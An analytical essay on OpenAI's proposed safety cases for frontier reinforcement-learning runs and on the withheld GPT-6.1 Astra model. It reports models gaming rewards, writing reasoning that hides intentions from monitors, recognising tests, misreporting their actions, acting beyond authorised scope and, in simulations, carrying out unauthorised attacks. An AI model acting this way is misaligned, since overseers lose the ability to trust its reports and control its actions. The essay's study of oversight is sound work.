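In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and that can withstand criticism. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

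Several of the proposals aim to stop a model from distorting the measurements used to evaluate it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting faults in their tasks. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which to block a model. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hides its intentions from monitors. Developers should store records of what agents did where nobody can edit them later.

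Under the proposals described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The developer must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem might invalidate the safety case.

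Vetoes reduce the number of unsafe runs that go ahead, but they also stop some safe ones. Suppose three reviewers decide independently, and each vetoes half of the unsafe runs and a tenth of the safe ones. One in eight unsafe runs would then go ahead, along with 73% of safe runs. In practice, the reviewers read the same safety case, so all three could miss the same hidden flaw.

A safety case also works more like a fixed floor on safety than a soft guarantee, because it argues that the risk is acceptable, and each version could be riskier than the last and still meet that standard. These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't determine whether a finished model is ready for use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and then to public use.

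A later OpenAI proposal would add capability thresholds. InfoCom reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross one. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity has weaknesses as V. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Unless the accompanying evaluations detected those gains, a model could become much more capable without triggering a check. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

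### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. There is no public evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra rewrote itself, so this is not a clear case of recursive self-improvement. The six questions still apply, because the case involves successive versions and a gate that stopped one of them.

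No single V ranks the new model against the old one on everything. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", in that it persisted more when a task became difficult. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Anyone who calls the new model an improvement therefore has to say by what measure.

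Whether there was a regression depends on which modifications count. If only public releases count, there was none, because GPT-6.1 Astra was a proposal that OpenAI rejected, and the released version stayed the same. If every trained version counts, there was one, because GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than the version before it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Those versions might inherit the faults, or the extra training might remove them. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

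The evidence comes from observation rather than proof. OpenAI's internal tests found faults in this model, which shows that the gate can stop a release but not how often it misses a fault. There is some reason to doubt that earlier releases met even a soft guarantee on safety. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint, though the simulations may not show how the released product behaves with all its safeguards.

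There is no public evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra interfered with the decision, although a model that misreports its actions could distort any test that relies on its reports. OpenAI could change the gate, because it sets the standard and runs the tests, and it has a commercial interest in the result. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says OpenAI probably made the right decision but argues that a private company should not make it. An outside standard would help if outsiders could also check the test results.

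Nothing guaranteed a corrected model by any particular date. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the wait for a newer model was about two months at most. A later wait could be longer, and the release alone doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the faults found in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the chatbot incident of 20 September, but that incident involved a different model.

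Safety was part of the release decision. Jain's reference to a "bar" suggests that honesty and scope had their own minimum standards, although a combined score that gave them enough weight could have produced the same result. GPT-6.1 Astra was below the bar and more deceptive than its predecessor, so it would have failed under either a fixed minimum or a no-regression rule. If OpenAI uses only a fixed minimum, a future model could be less honest than the one it replaces and still pass.
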